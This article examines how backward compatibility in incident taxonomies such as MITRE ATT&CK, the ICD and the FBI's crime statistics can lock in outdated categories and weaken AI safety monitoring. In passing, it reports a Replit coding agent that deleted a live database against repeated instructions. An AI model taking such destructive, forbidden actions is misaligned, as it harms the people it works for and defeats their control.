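# Backward compatibility in incident taxonomies and its effect on AI safety monitoring

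## Incident taxonomies and what depends on them

An incident taxonomy is a set of categories for classifying recorded incidents, such as cyberattacks, accidents, or harms in which an AI system played a part. Government agencies, companies and research groups maintain these taxonomies so that they can count events of one kind, compare one year with the next and decide which defences to pay for. Over time, engineers write software that looks for the category codes, auditors compare yearly totals, and legislatures require reports that use the categories. Changing a category disrupts the work that depends on it, which gives maintainers a reason to keep it unchanged even after the technology has changed. How far this keeps outdated ideas of danger in use in AI safety monitoring is an open question.

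### From event to category

An event usually enters an incident database through someone's report of it. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, collect third-party reports such as press articles. If an event fits their definition of an incident, which includes near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), they either open a new numbered incident or attach the report to an existing one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 3,000 reports covering just over 750 incidents.

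Categories are added to incidents later, as a separate layer. Two taxonomies were in regular use on that database in 2024. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by the harm they did. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. Each covered less than a third of the incidents.

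Even the number of incidents depends on editorial judgement. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could treat this as one long incident or as a separate incident for each family. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. Some records described the same event, and merging 115 duplicates left 487.

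Each record then gets an identifier, a fixed code that software can use to refer to it. In the agent registry, for instance, AIR-2025-0061 refers to a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry never reassigns a code, and each contains only a year and a serial number, so the curators can correct a record's labels without changing its identifier. Kumar and colleagues took this separation of identifiers from labels from two older cybersecurity schemes: CVE, which numbers individual software flaws, and CWE, which classifies the types of weakness behind them.

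Categories can have identifiers too, but the separation is harder to maintain for them. A record's identifier points to the same event even if people later change their judgment of it, whereas a category's definition can change while its code stays the same.

A definition also reflects a threat model, a set of assumptions about what can go wrong, through whom and how. US federal agencies, for example, sort their security incidents by "attack vector". The list includes phishing emails, removable media, lost or stolen equipment, attacks from websites, and "improper usage", which covers authorised users who break an organisation's rules. Most of these categories involve a person who attacks, misbehaves or loses equipment. An agency filing something like the Replit deletion would have to treat the agent as a rule-breaking user or choose "Other / Unknown", a catch-all for cases the scheme was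 not designed for. In the agent registry, 92 of the 487 records are safety failures of this kind, which no adversary triggered.

### What people build on the categories

A detection rule is a query that runs over a computer system's logs and raises an alert when it finds a match. Its author usually labels it with an entry from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups techniques (how an attacker does something) under tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve). For example, the natural label for a rule that detects someone switching off a machine's security software was the tactic Defense Evasion (identifier TA0005) until April 2026, when MITRE split that tactic in two. In Elastic's security software, every alert from such a rule stores its own copy of the tactic's identifier and name.

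Dashboards count those stored labels. A panel showing evasion alerts per month may be little more than a filter for alerts whose tactic field equals TA0005. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* gives almost exactly this filter as an example of what customers need to check after the split. The person reading the panel sees a number and a trend line, and normally has no reason to look up the definition of TA0005.

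Audits cover longer periods, and a change in reporting rules during that time can obscure what the auditors want to measure. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Information Security* (2017) that agencies' incident reports rose every year from 5,503 in fiscal year 2006 to 77,183 in 2015, then fell by 60% to 30,899 in 2016. GAO judged that the drop was probably due to new guidelines, under which agencies no longer had to report non-cyber incidents, scans, probes or attempted access.

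In fiscal year 2014 the two exempted groups made up 25% and 19% of incidents. If those shares held in 2015, removing both groups would have cut the total to roughly 43,000, leaving a fall of about 12,000 unexplained. An official at the Department of Homeland Security suggested that better blocking of malicious traffic had contributed. CyberScoop reported another rule change, under which agencies had to report only incidents that affected their operations. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Grant Schneider, then the acting federal chief information security officer, called the 2016 data "not comparable" with earlier years.

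The same figures go into a yearly summary of agencies' incidents that the White House budget office (OMB) must send to Congress under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Agencies must classify each incident by vector. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) lists 32,211 incidents in nine categories. "Other / Unknown" incidents fell from 11,144 to 5,687 in a year, or from 38% to 18% of each year's total, and OMB took this as evidence that agencies had become better at detecting and categorising attacks.

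That may well be right, but the category includes both incidents whose cause investigators could not find and incidents whose cause they found but could not match to any of the other vectors. A fall in the total does not show which kind became less common, and only the second kind would indicate that the list of vectors needed revising.

In this case Congress required the summary, but the definitions of the vectors come from technical guidance, which officials can amend without a new law. Some newer AI laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, define a reportable incident in the statute itself (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

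### Two kinds of compatibility

Software engineers call a new version backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works. For a taxonomy, this involves two separate conditions. A revision has format compatibility if existing filters, rules and forms still run and find the identifiers they refer to. It has meaning compatibility if the results still mean what they meant before. Software can test format compatibility automatically, because a missing code produces an error or an empty chart, but testing meaning compatibility takes someone who knows both the old and new definitions.

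How much a revision disturbs depends on what the maintainers do to the category.

Adding a category can lower the count in an existing one even when the incidents themselves haven't changed. MITRE introduced a technique called Social Engineering in April 2026, for example, and Elastic tells customers that new techniques of this kind require no remapping. Every old filter still runs. But if analysts had been filing such cases elsewhere, often in a catch-all, the count there will drop when they start using the new category.

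*Merging* categories loses detail but is easy to automate. MITRE combined Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into a single new entry, so each old label maps to exactly one new label. A program can update every record using only a crosswalk, a published table that maps old categories to new ones. But nobody can recover the old labels from the new ones alone.

*Splitting* a category takes more work, because an old label could now map to two or more new ones, and someone has to go back to the underlying case to decide which is correct. Elastic therefore asks customers to review their remaining evasion rules one at a time and decide whether each detects an attempt to avoid notice or an attempt to disable a defence. Doing the same for past records is called reclassification, and the work grows with the size of the archive.

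MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April define two ways of *retiring* a category in ATT&CK. An entry is revoked if it has a named replacement, which software can follow the pointer to, and deprecated if it has none, in which case its users must find another category or do without. Retired entries can also be restored. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version of the catalogue, version 20, restored a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11.

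### A worked example

Suppose a company's security team has a category called "evasion", with the identifier E1. The category receives 100 alerts a month. In 70 of them an attacker was hiding, for instance by disguising a malicious file as a harmless one, and in 30 the attacker was disabling defences. A dashboard panel counts the alerts labelled E1. The maintainers now consider splitting the category. The attackers carry on as before, and nobody edits the panel.

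| What the maintainers do | Identifiers afterwards | Alerts that really occur | What the panel displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the category | E1 = evasion | 100 | 100 |
| Split it and reuse the old identifier | E1 = hiding, E2 = disabling defences | 100 | 70 |
| Split it and issue two new identifiers | E2 = hiding, E3 = disabling defences | 100 | 0, until someone rebuilds the panel |

If the maintainers reuse E1 with a different meaning, the panel keeps working but displays a 30% fall that never happened. If they create two new identifiers instead, the panel stops working and the old series ends, but E1 never has two meanings. Someone will probably call to ask about a drop from 100 to zero, whereas a drop to 70 looks like an ordinary good month, and a manager might even credit it to a recent security purchase.

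Because stored alerts keep their old labels, switching to a reused E1 halfway through a month also mixes the two definitions. The panel will count 50 alerts under the old definition and 35 under the new one, and the total of 85 matches neither definition's count for a full month. Elastic warns that this can happen in its own product, where changing a rule's label affects only future alerts, so a filter on TA0005 can return old and new meanings together. In the invented example, the fix is simple once someone knows it is needed, because a filter that accepts either E1 or E2 brings the panel back to 100.

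Keeping the category avoids all of this, but it can mask changes in attackers' methods, a drawback that the table does not show. Suppose alerts for hiding fall from 70 a month to 40, while alerts for disabling defences rise from 30 to 60. The panel still displays 100, even though the more destructive behaviour has doubled and the team may need quite different defences against it.

### The dilemma

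Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of AI incident governance. They ask how to choose categories that stay meaningful as the technology changes "without continual revision that breaks comparability over time". Their example is a taxonomy that classifies incidents by technical method. If it had been designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Old queries would still run and yearly totals would still add up, but the categories would no longer distinguish the cases that matter most.

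A category set's revision lag is the time between when it becomes inadequate and when maintainers change it. A long lag alone does not show that downstream users caused the delay, because maintainers may lack staff, disagree about the replacement, or have too few cases to know where to draw the new boundaries.

Some people think that dependence on old incident categories holds back revision, because every rule, dashboard and law that uses a category makes that category harder to change. Others think that monitoring needs stable categories, since nobody can tell whether a danger is growing if its definition changed during the count. A third group thinks that the conflict between revision and stability is largely avoidable, because maintainers can publish numbered versions of a taxonomy and relabel old records to match.

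AI safety monitoring may be weak mainly because incidents and details never reach a database, rather than because of problems with taxonomies. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing AI databases contain only publicly reported or voluntarily submitted information, while developers hold the full documentation of their systems. Sidhu and colleagues are interested in taxonomies, but they also identify the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

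The agent registry illustrates how much this can matter. Among its 336 records of generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, 24% involved actual harm. When Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%, even though the category definitions stayed the same.

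## The view that dependence on old categories holds back revision

Two older bodies of work support the view that a taxonomy is slower to change when people, tools, reports and laws rely on its categories. Economists have studied how an early choice of technology can persist despite better alternatives, and sociologists have studied why a classification becomes hard to change once many organisations use it.

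### Path dependence and the typewriter keyboard

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the history of the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1860s, Christopher Sholes built a typewriter that jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington more or less settled the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and engineers were already finding ways to build typewriters that didn't need the arrangement. One rival layout, "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

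QWERTY became the standard anyway in the 1890s, and David gives three reasons. First, a typewriter was useful only to someone who knew its layout. Second, the more offices owned QWERTY machines, the more reason typists had to learn QWERTY, which made those machines a better purchase. Third, retraining typists cost more than changing a machine's keys, so makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY keyboards.

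Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled this general logic using technologies that improve as more people adopt them. David illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one white ball. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. In versions where the leader's advantage grows strongly enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, but nobody can say beforehand which colour it will be. Arthur concluded that the winning technology is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

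David's three conditions have close counterparts in incident taxonomies. Detection rules, dashboards and reporting forms must use the same codes to work together. Each new tool that adopts a taxonomy gives analysts more reason to learn it and other vendors more reason to support it. Investments in labelled archives and staff training lose some of their value when the categories change. Leaving an old code in place also takes a maintainer almost no work, while adding a new one would require thousands of users to edit their own rules.

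The keyboard example is disputed. David wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the faster Dvorak layout supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of early keyboard competition, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies that they cite put Dvorak typists ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, far less than the 20–40% in an Apple advertisement that David quoted. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout, describes the Navy experiments as biased at best and fabricated at worst.

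The critics also argue more generally that if a better option exists and the gain exceeds the cost of switching, someone can usually profit by switching. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that markets correct their mistakes and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no mistake. He added that what is profitable for one firm can differ from what is best for everyone who uses the system. In his view, the critics were as obliged to show that the present outcome is close to the best one as he was to show that it isn't.

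David's reply successfully defends path dependence in general, but it gives little support to the claim that QWERTY was a costly error, since the measured differences in typing speed are small.

The critics' argument from profit is weaker for incident taxonomies, because an entrepreneur with a better list of categories cannot sell it to agencies that must report under the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, themselves acknowledge that less is known about path dependence outside markets. But an organisation such as MITRE can publish a revised taxonomy on a set date and expect most users to follow, whereas nobody controlled the whole system of typists, typing schools, offices and manufacturers that kept the old keyboard in use. If such an organisation keeps an outdated category, its own reasons for doing so are probably part of the explanation.

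### Classifications with an installed base

A system's installed base is everything that already uses it. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argue that new infrastructure must always contend with the "inertia of the installed base". For example, optical fibres run along old railway lines, and engineers design new systems to be backward compatible with old ones.

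Their own case was the Worm Community System, software meant to become the main information resource for some 1,400 biologists studying a tiny worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most of those they asked liked the system, but most had not signed on, so being well liked was evidently not enough to get it adopted. Many used the general internet tools then spreading. However, the study was about software rather than categories, and the biologists' move to the early web suggests that people can change their habits quickly when an alternative is useful enough.

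The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to record causes of death, is a closer parallel. Its maintainers have revised it roughly every ten years since 1900. Bowker (1996), in *The History of Information Infrastructures*, quotes the preface to the 1938 revision, in which the responsible conference said it had tried not to change the items or their numbers, so that statistics would remain comparable and clerks could keep their working habits. To achieve this, the conference wrote, "many possible improvements in matters of form and order were abandoned".

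Maintainers rarely say in writing that dependence on old categories holds back revision. Bowker concludes that the International Classification of Diseases "inevitably lags behind the field of medicine". Even after the maintainers had finished the ninth revision, a committee representing the Nordic countries delayed its adoption for several years because it judged that switching would cost more than it was worth. For a long time the list had only 200 headings because that was the number of lines that fitted on a census office's standard sheet.

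Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied the ICD alongside classifications of nursing work, tuberculosis patients and race under apartheid. They observe that maintainers may know about an anomaly but find it too difficult, politically or bureaucratically, to add to the system. They caution, however, that no system stays locked in forever, because the people and things it classifies keep resisting it. The ICD fits both observations, since its maintainers gave up improvements to protect their users but still reached a tenth revision and made the list far longer.

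### How dependence could delay revision

Even a conscientious maintainer will hear far more about the problems caused by splitting an outdated category than about the harm caused by keeping it. A split causes problems on the day of release, and the people affected notice at once and know whom to complain to. An engineer's dashboard may go blank, or an analyst may have to review 200 rules. The harm from keeping the category is much harder to trace. A security team may overlook a new kind of attack because alerts about it are grouped with older, harmless ones, but the team won't know it has anything to complain about, and the people the attack harms may never have heard of the taxonomy.

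Adding a category causes less trouble than changing a taxonomy's broader structure, so maintainers can respond to new threats with new entries alone. The 1938 conference made a similar choice when it gave up improvements in "form and order". After several such revisions, a taxonomy can have many up-to-date entries under headings written for a different set of dangers.

Incidents that fit no specific category end up in the broadest one, or in "other". ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic may be one such catch-all. When a taxonomy has many catch-alls, the size of the problem can be hard to see. Bowker and Star found "not elsewhere classified" throughout the ICD but never as a top-level category, which keeps uncertainty from being concentrated too heavily in any one disease. Jacques Bertillon, the Paris statistician who drafted the original list, estimated that the leftover categories together would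 have put over half of the causes of death in Paris in 1900 under "other".

A growing catch-all category also leaves maintainers with more records to reclassify when they split it, so delay can become a reason for further delay. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, each new typist who learned the layout similarly made switching more expensive.

Whatever was new about an incident may then be recorded only in its free-text description, which an ordinary dashboard cannot count. Before doctors recognised AIDS, for example, people with the disease would have died of various infections, and officials would have recorded those deaths under many different headings. Bowker writes that such cases are virtually impossible to find in the old statistics. Historians have a few candidates, including a Norwegian family who died in the 1950s, because someone thought the deaths strange enough to describe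 in detail. An AI incident database whose fields predate AI agents could hide new patterns in the same way.

Finally, organisations may begin to judge themselves by the old list. A security team can report the percentage of listed techniques for which it has a detection rule, and its managers can set 90% as a target. Staff then spend their time writing rules for the listed techniques that lack them, and a threat that the list omits does not count as a gap. Detection rules mostly find the techniques they were written to detect, so the resulting records make the list seem more complete than it is.

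Bowker and Star call a process of this kind "convergence", in which people change the world until a system's description of it becomes true. For instance, if clinics record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, their records can only show schizophrenia as a physical disorder. In a milder case, American psychoanalysts had to use an official list of psychiatric diagnoses to get insurers to pay, even though the list contradicted their theories. They came to use its categories as shorthand among themselves.

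The evidence is stronger for some steps in this sequence than for others. The ICD's history shows that its maintainers were concerned for existing users and reluctant to restructure it. It is plausible that coverage targets lead people to overlook new dangers, but these sources do not test this for incident monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outdated categories could explain part of that, but so could monitors that lacked the necessary data or had badly chosen alert thresholds.

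### How much delay is reasonable

Revising a taxonomy every month would be excessive, so some revision lag must be sensible. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much.

Let F be the full cost of one revision to maintainers and downstream users together, including edited rules and broken trend lines. Monitoring gets worse as categories age, so suppose the loss is zero just after a revision and then grows steadily. After one year it is running at g per year, after two years at 2g per year, and so on. If the maintainers revise every T years, the loss builds up to gT²/2 between revisions (the area of a triangle with base T and height gT). Adding F and dividing by the number of years gives the average yearly cost:

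F/T + gT/2

Waiting longer spreads the cost of the revision over more years but increases the monitoring loss. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2F/g).

| Cost of a revision (F) | Yearly growth in monitoring loss (g) | Best interval (T) | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 years | 40 |
| 400 | 8 | 10 years | 80 |
| 100 | 32 | 2.5 years | 80 |

The second row could represent a taxonomy with many more downstream users, where a revision costs four times as much and the best interval between revisions doubles. A widely used taxonomy should therefore lag further behind events than an obscure one, even if its maintainers make no mistakes. The third row could represent a faster-moving technology, where the loss grows four times as quickly and the maintainers should revise twice as often.

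A moderate delay also adds fairly little to the average yearly cost. With the numbers in the first row, revising every ten years instead of every five raises it from 40 to 50. Revising every 20 years raises it to 85.

Lock-in here means lag that persists beyond the best interval because of dependence on the old categories. Even careful maintainers can drift into it. Suppose the true values are F = 100 and g = 8, but the maintainers hear every complaint about a revision and notice only a quarter of the monitoring loss. They will act as if g were 2 and revise every ten years, twice the best interval. If they notice only a sixteenth of the loss, they will wait 20 years, which is the correct interval for the loss they noticed.

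In real taxonomies, a new technology can make the loss jump suddenly, in which case maintainers should revise when the technology arrives instead of waiting for the scheduled date. If each revision requires someone to relabel the whole archive, F also grows over time, and later intervals should be longer than earlier ones. The hardest part of applying the model is estimating g, because much of the loss consists of dangers that nobody noticed.

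Liebowitz and Margolis draw a related distinction in their 1998 article. An old choice may persist harmlessly, or it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen and cost too much to reverse. They count persistence as inefficient only if people could have known about a better option and switched to it for less than it was worth. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, considered their scheme of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. The scheme still helps guard against hindsight here, because maintainers who wrote their categories before AI agents existed made no error by leaving agents out. They would be in error only if they kept those categories after the problem was clear and a worthwhile replacement was available.

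### What would show lock-in

Demonstrating lock-in in a particular taxonomy would first require establishing when its categories became inadequate and when the maintainers could have known. A growing catch-all category, repeated proposals for the same split, or published complaints from analysts would help date both. It would also require showing that a workable alternative existed at the time.

The reason for the delay matters as much as its length. Meeting minutes, public discussions or release notes might show that maintainers rejected a change in order to protect existing rules or trend lines. Without such records, an outsider would struggle to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of staff.

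Comparing taxonomies could also help show whether dependence causes delay. If it does, heavily used taxonomies should change more slowly than little-used ones that face equally rapid changes in threats. Maintainers should also revise sooner once a tool converts old labels automatically, because revision then creates less work for users. But if a young AI incident database with few downstream users keeps outdated fields as long as heavily used databases do, dependence is probably not the main cause.

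Slower revision of heavily used taxonomies would not prove lock-in, because under the model these taxonomies should be revised more slowly. An investigator would also have to estimate how much harm the delay caused. One way is to relabel a sample of old incidents under the proposed categories, then check whether a danger would have become visible earlier and whether anyone could have acted on it.

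By this standard, even the history of the ICD is not proof. The maintainers explained in the 1938 preface why they held back, but Bowker does not estimate what the abandoned improvements would have been worth. The Nordic committee compared the costs and benefits of switching and decided to wait. That delay looks rational unless the committee overlooked some of the benefits.

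## The view that monitoring needs stable categories

The 1938 conference that revised the international list of diseases gave up improvements so that statisticians could keep comparing deaths across decades. Defenders of stable categories think this is often a good trade.

### What a constant definition is good for

A count of incidents depends on how many events happen and on what share of them the definition captures. Suppose harmful failures of AI agents fall by 20% in a year, while a new definition captures a share of them 1.5 times as large as the old one did. The count rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), so the agents appear to be getting worse even though they fail less often. Dividing by hours of use doesn't help, because the error is in the count. An auditor with only the two totals can't separate the two factors, the same difficulty GAO ran into with federal incident reports in 2016.

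Organisations also need common categories to pool what they know. Contributors to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem*, a MITRE project, voluntarily share records of the ATT&CK techniques they have seen attackers use. The project anonymises the records and combines them across vendors and countries. The totals make sense only if every contributor uses a given code for the same behaviour. Pooling could matter even more for AI failures, since a single developer may see too few serious ones to notice a pattern.

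Anyone with a legal duty to report incidents needs to know beforehand what the duty covers. Engineers have to log the right data before anything goes wrong, and lawyers may have only days to decide whether an event qualifies. If the definition kept changing, cautious companies would report everything and others would wait to be told. Sharing a definition also helps, as New York's adoption of California's spares AI developers from learning a second one. But legal certainty mostly requires clear wording and advance notice. A company can be less sure of its duties under a vague definition that never changes than under a precise one that changes on an announced date.

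### Do attackers really change?

Keeping categories stable has few drawbacks if the dangers themselves change slowly. Brian Donohue argued at a MITRE conference in October 2025 that cyber threats do change slowly. He is a researcher at Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' computers and online accounts for attacks. According to the abstract on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page, attackers mostly use the same small set of techniques they have used for years, and their aims and abilities stay much the same even as the names of threats change. Donohue attributes the impression of constant change to new technologies, what defenders happen to see, and the industry's obsession with novelty.

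The talk was about which techniques security teams should prioritise, and its abstract doesn't discuss how often MITRE should revise its catalogue. But if Donohue is right, the monitoring loss in the cost model above grows slowly, and maintainers can leave long intervals between revisions.

The data come from Red Canary's own detections. The company labels its detection rules with ATT&CK techniques where it can, then counts which techniques appear in confirmed threats. It found more than 110,000 such threats in 2025. Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026) reports that over five years, 46% of detections involved at least one of the ten most common techniques, and 63% at least one of the top twenty. PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, has ranked in the top four every year since the first report in 2019, according to Red Canary's *Threat sounds vol. 6* (2026), a playlist with a song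 for each technique.

These percentages are high for a catalogue with hundreds of entries, but they measure concentration and don't show whether the same techniques stayed common. Any five-year period has a top ten, even if the leading techniques in its first year had vanished by its last. Matt (2026) writes in *AI and browser threats stand out in the 2026 Threat Detection Report* that the top ten rarely gains more than two or three new techniques in a year, but even two a year could replace most of the list within five years.

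The yearly rankings suggest that something like this happened. Red Canary's (2020) top ten for 2019 included process injection (running malicious code inside a legitimate program), scheduled tasks and shared Windows folders. Cloud accounts top the 2025 list, which also includes cloud storage and two ways of abusing email rules. Only PowerShell and copying tools onto a victim's machine are clearly on both lists.

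Donohue could reply that the company had started looking in new places, and there is good evidence for that. In 2019 many of its detections came from customers who had called for help after one piece of malware, TrickBot, had spread through their networks. The company later invested in monitoring cloud services. In *Ranking the top threats and techniques for the first half of 2025*, Donohue (2025) attributes a fivefold rise in detections involving user identities to wider use of identity security products and better detection, and warns against reading it as a direct measure of attackers' behaviour.

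The same reasoning weakens the evidence for constancy, since detection rules mostly find what they were written to find. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of the techniques in the catalogue had not been reported by any of 22 major industry sources. This may be because attackers seldom use those techniques or because defenders seldom notice them.

ATT&CK itself also changed between the two rankings. In 2020 MITRE divided many techniques into sub-techniques, and PowerShell, previously its own technique (T1086), became a sub-technique (T1059.001) of a broader one. Donohue (2021), in *Hindsight is 2020*, explained that some of Red Canary's rules now pointed to broad techniques and others to sub-techniques, so the company ranked the broad ones and called the result imperfect. The 2025 list ranks sub-techniques separately. Some of what analysts called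 "Scripting" in 2019 may therefore appear under "Windows Command Shell" in 2025. Anyone testing whether attackers have changed needs stable categories, whether or not Donohue is right.

Red Canary also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells detection services and is now part of the security company Zscaler, as Sandhu (2025) notes in *Understanding Red Canary's 2025 Threat Detection Report*. Matt writes on the company's blog that focusing on these techniques can "virtually cut your organization's risk in half". The 46% figure doesn't support that claim, because it is a share of detections, not damage, and a rare technique could cause most of the losses.

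Other vendors have reasons to stress change. CrowdStrike (2026) introduces its threat report by claiming that AI is rewriting the rules of cyber defence. Picus Labs, which also counts ATT&CK techniques, found a 38% decline in attackers encrypting victims' data in 2025 and a surge in techniques for staying hidden. It concluded that the risk profile had "inverted", according to Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026).

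### From attackers to AI systems

Donohue's argument carries over fairly well to attackers who use AI. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) calls AI-powered threats "an evolution in tooling, not a revolution in attack techniques". One of its examples is a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disrupted in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for 80–90% of the tactical work. The agent scanned for vulnerabilities, tested stolen credentials, moved between machines and extracted data, all of which ATT&CK already covered. But ATT&CK's technique labels would not record that software did most of the work, and automation affects how many victims a small group can attack at once.

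The argument is much weaker for failures of AI systems themselves. Old attack techniques keep working while the systems they exploit stay in use. PowerShell, for example, has remained popular with attackers partly because nearly every Windows computer has it. When organisations moved their data to the cloud, attackers followed. Digitalisation World's *Red Canary detects spike in cloud account compromises* reports that these compromises rose from 46th to fourth in Red Canary's ranking for 2023, which the company's chief security officer called unprecedented in its data. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but cloud account compromises could hardly have ranked high when few customers used cloud accounts.

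AI developers release more capable models every few months and connect them to new tools, so AI lacks the stable environment that kept old attack techniques useful. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges that traditional cybersecurity models "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI", which is why MITRE created ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But ATLAS is about adversaries, so it doesn't cover incidents without one, such as the Replit agent reportedly deleting a live database.

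Some of the novelty may still be an illusion of the kind Donohue describes. Human administrators deleted live databases by mistake long before AI agents did. The way the deletion happened is new, but a taxonomy that recorded only the result could have stayed the same.

### The FBI's missing year

After the FBI changed how it collected crime statistics in 2021, it could not say with confidence whether crime in the United States had risen or fallen that year.

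The FBI began gathering crime counts from local police in 1930. Under its Summary Reporting System, an agency recorded only the most serious offence in each incident, so if a robber killed someone, the statistics showed a murder and no robbery. The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which dates from the 1980s, records each incident in detail, including up to ten offences, the time, the weapon, and the relationship between victim and offender. In *New and Better Crime Data for the Nation*, Christman and Piquero, who led the FBI division and the statistics bureau responsible for the change, expected it to give a far fuller account of crime.

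The two systems ran side by side for decades. In December 2015, when NIBRS covered about 36% of the population, the FBI announced that it would accept only NIBRS data from January 1, 2021. The government spent more than $120 million helping agencies prepare. Before the deadline, the FBI expected 75% of agencies, covering 81% of the population, to be using the new system, according to the blog Crime in America.

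In 2021, 62.7% of agencies, covering 64.8% of the population, actually reported data, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2022*. The New York and Los Angeles police departments were missing. CNN (2022) reported that only 2% of California's more than 700 agencies had sent any data, and only two agencies in Florida had.

The table below gives the share of the population covered each year. The figures for 2021 onwards come from the FBI's summaries, including *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Those for 2020 come from the Council on Criminal Justice's *3. Completeness* and FactCheck.org's *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024).

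| Year | Covered by NIBRS | Covered by either system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 57% | 97% |
| 2021 | 64.8% | 64.8% (old system closed) |
| 2022 | 76.9% | 93.5% (old system reopened) |
| 2024 | 87.2% | 95.6% |
| 2025 | 89.5% | 96.2% |

The FBI left national trend tables out of its 2021 report. It and the Bureau of Justice Statistics published estimates for the missing agencies, with wide margins of error. The FBI then changed its method for estimating 2021 twice in two years. The second change, in 2024, lowered the 2021 murder total by 1,074, while other revisions raised the 2022 total by 625. The revised figures showed a rise in violent crime from 2021 to 2022, which the FBI had first reported as a fall.

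Donald Trump's presidential campaign presented the revision as proof that crime had gone up under President Biden, although violent crime was still lower in 2022 than in 2020. Two crime-data experts told FactCheck.org they saw no evidence of dishonesty, but one of them, Adam Gelb, said the FBI's handling of the change had undermined public confidence. The other, Jeff Asher, points out that the revised 2021 estimate for violent crime falls outside the 95% confidence interval that the government published in 2022. He advises people to ignore the 2021 data altogether.

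National coverage recovered after one year because the FBI began accepting the old format again for 2022. The move to the new system has taken much longer, and 1,976 agencies still reported in the old format for 2025, five years after the FBI had meant to retire it. The FBI still marks the 2021 figures as not comparable with other years, and that may never change.

### New categories or a bad switch?

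Most of this damage came from how the FBI made the switch. Total coverage collapsed because the FBI stopped accepting data from agencies that could still report only in the old format. NIBRS coverage grew from 57% of the population in 2020 to about 65% in 2021. When the FBI accepted the old format again, total coverage rose by almost 30 percentage points, even though NIBRS and its new categories stayed in use.

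Analysts could also produce the old series from the new records. For its 2022 national totals, the FBI converted NIBRS data into the old format and added them to the counts from agencies that hadn't switched. Converting in this direction is easy, since an analyst can drop all but the most serious offence from a detailed record. If an incident involved both a murder and a robbery, the old count shows only the murder, and nobody can recover the robbery from it.

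The FBI also had a less risky option. Starting in 2012, the Bureau of Justice Statistics worked with the FBI on a plan to move 400 carefully chosen agencies to NIBRS and estimate national trends from that sample. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, the 2015 announcement replaced that plan with one to move every agency in the country.

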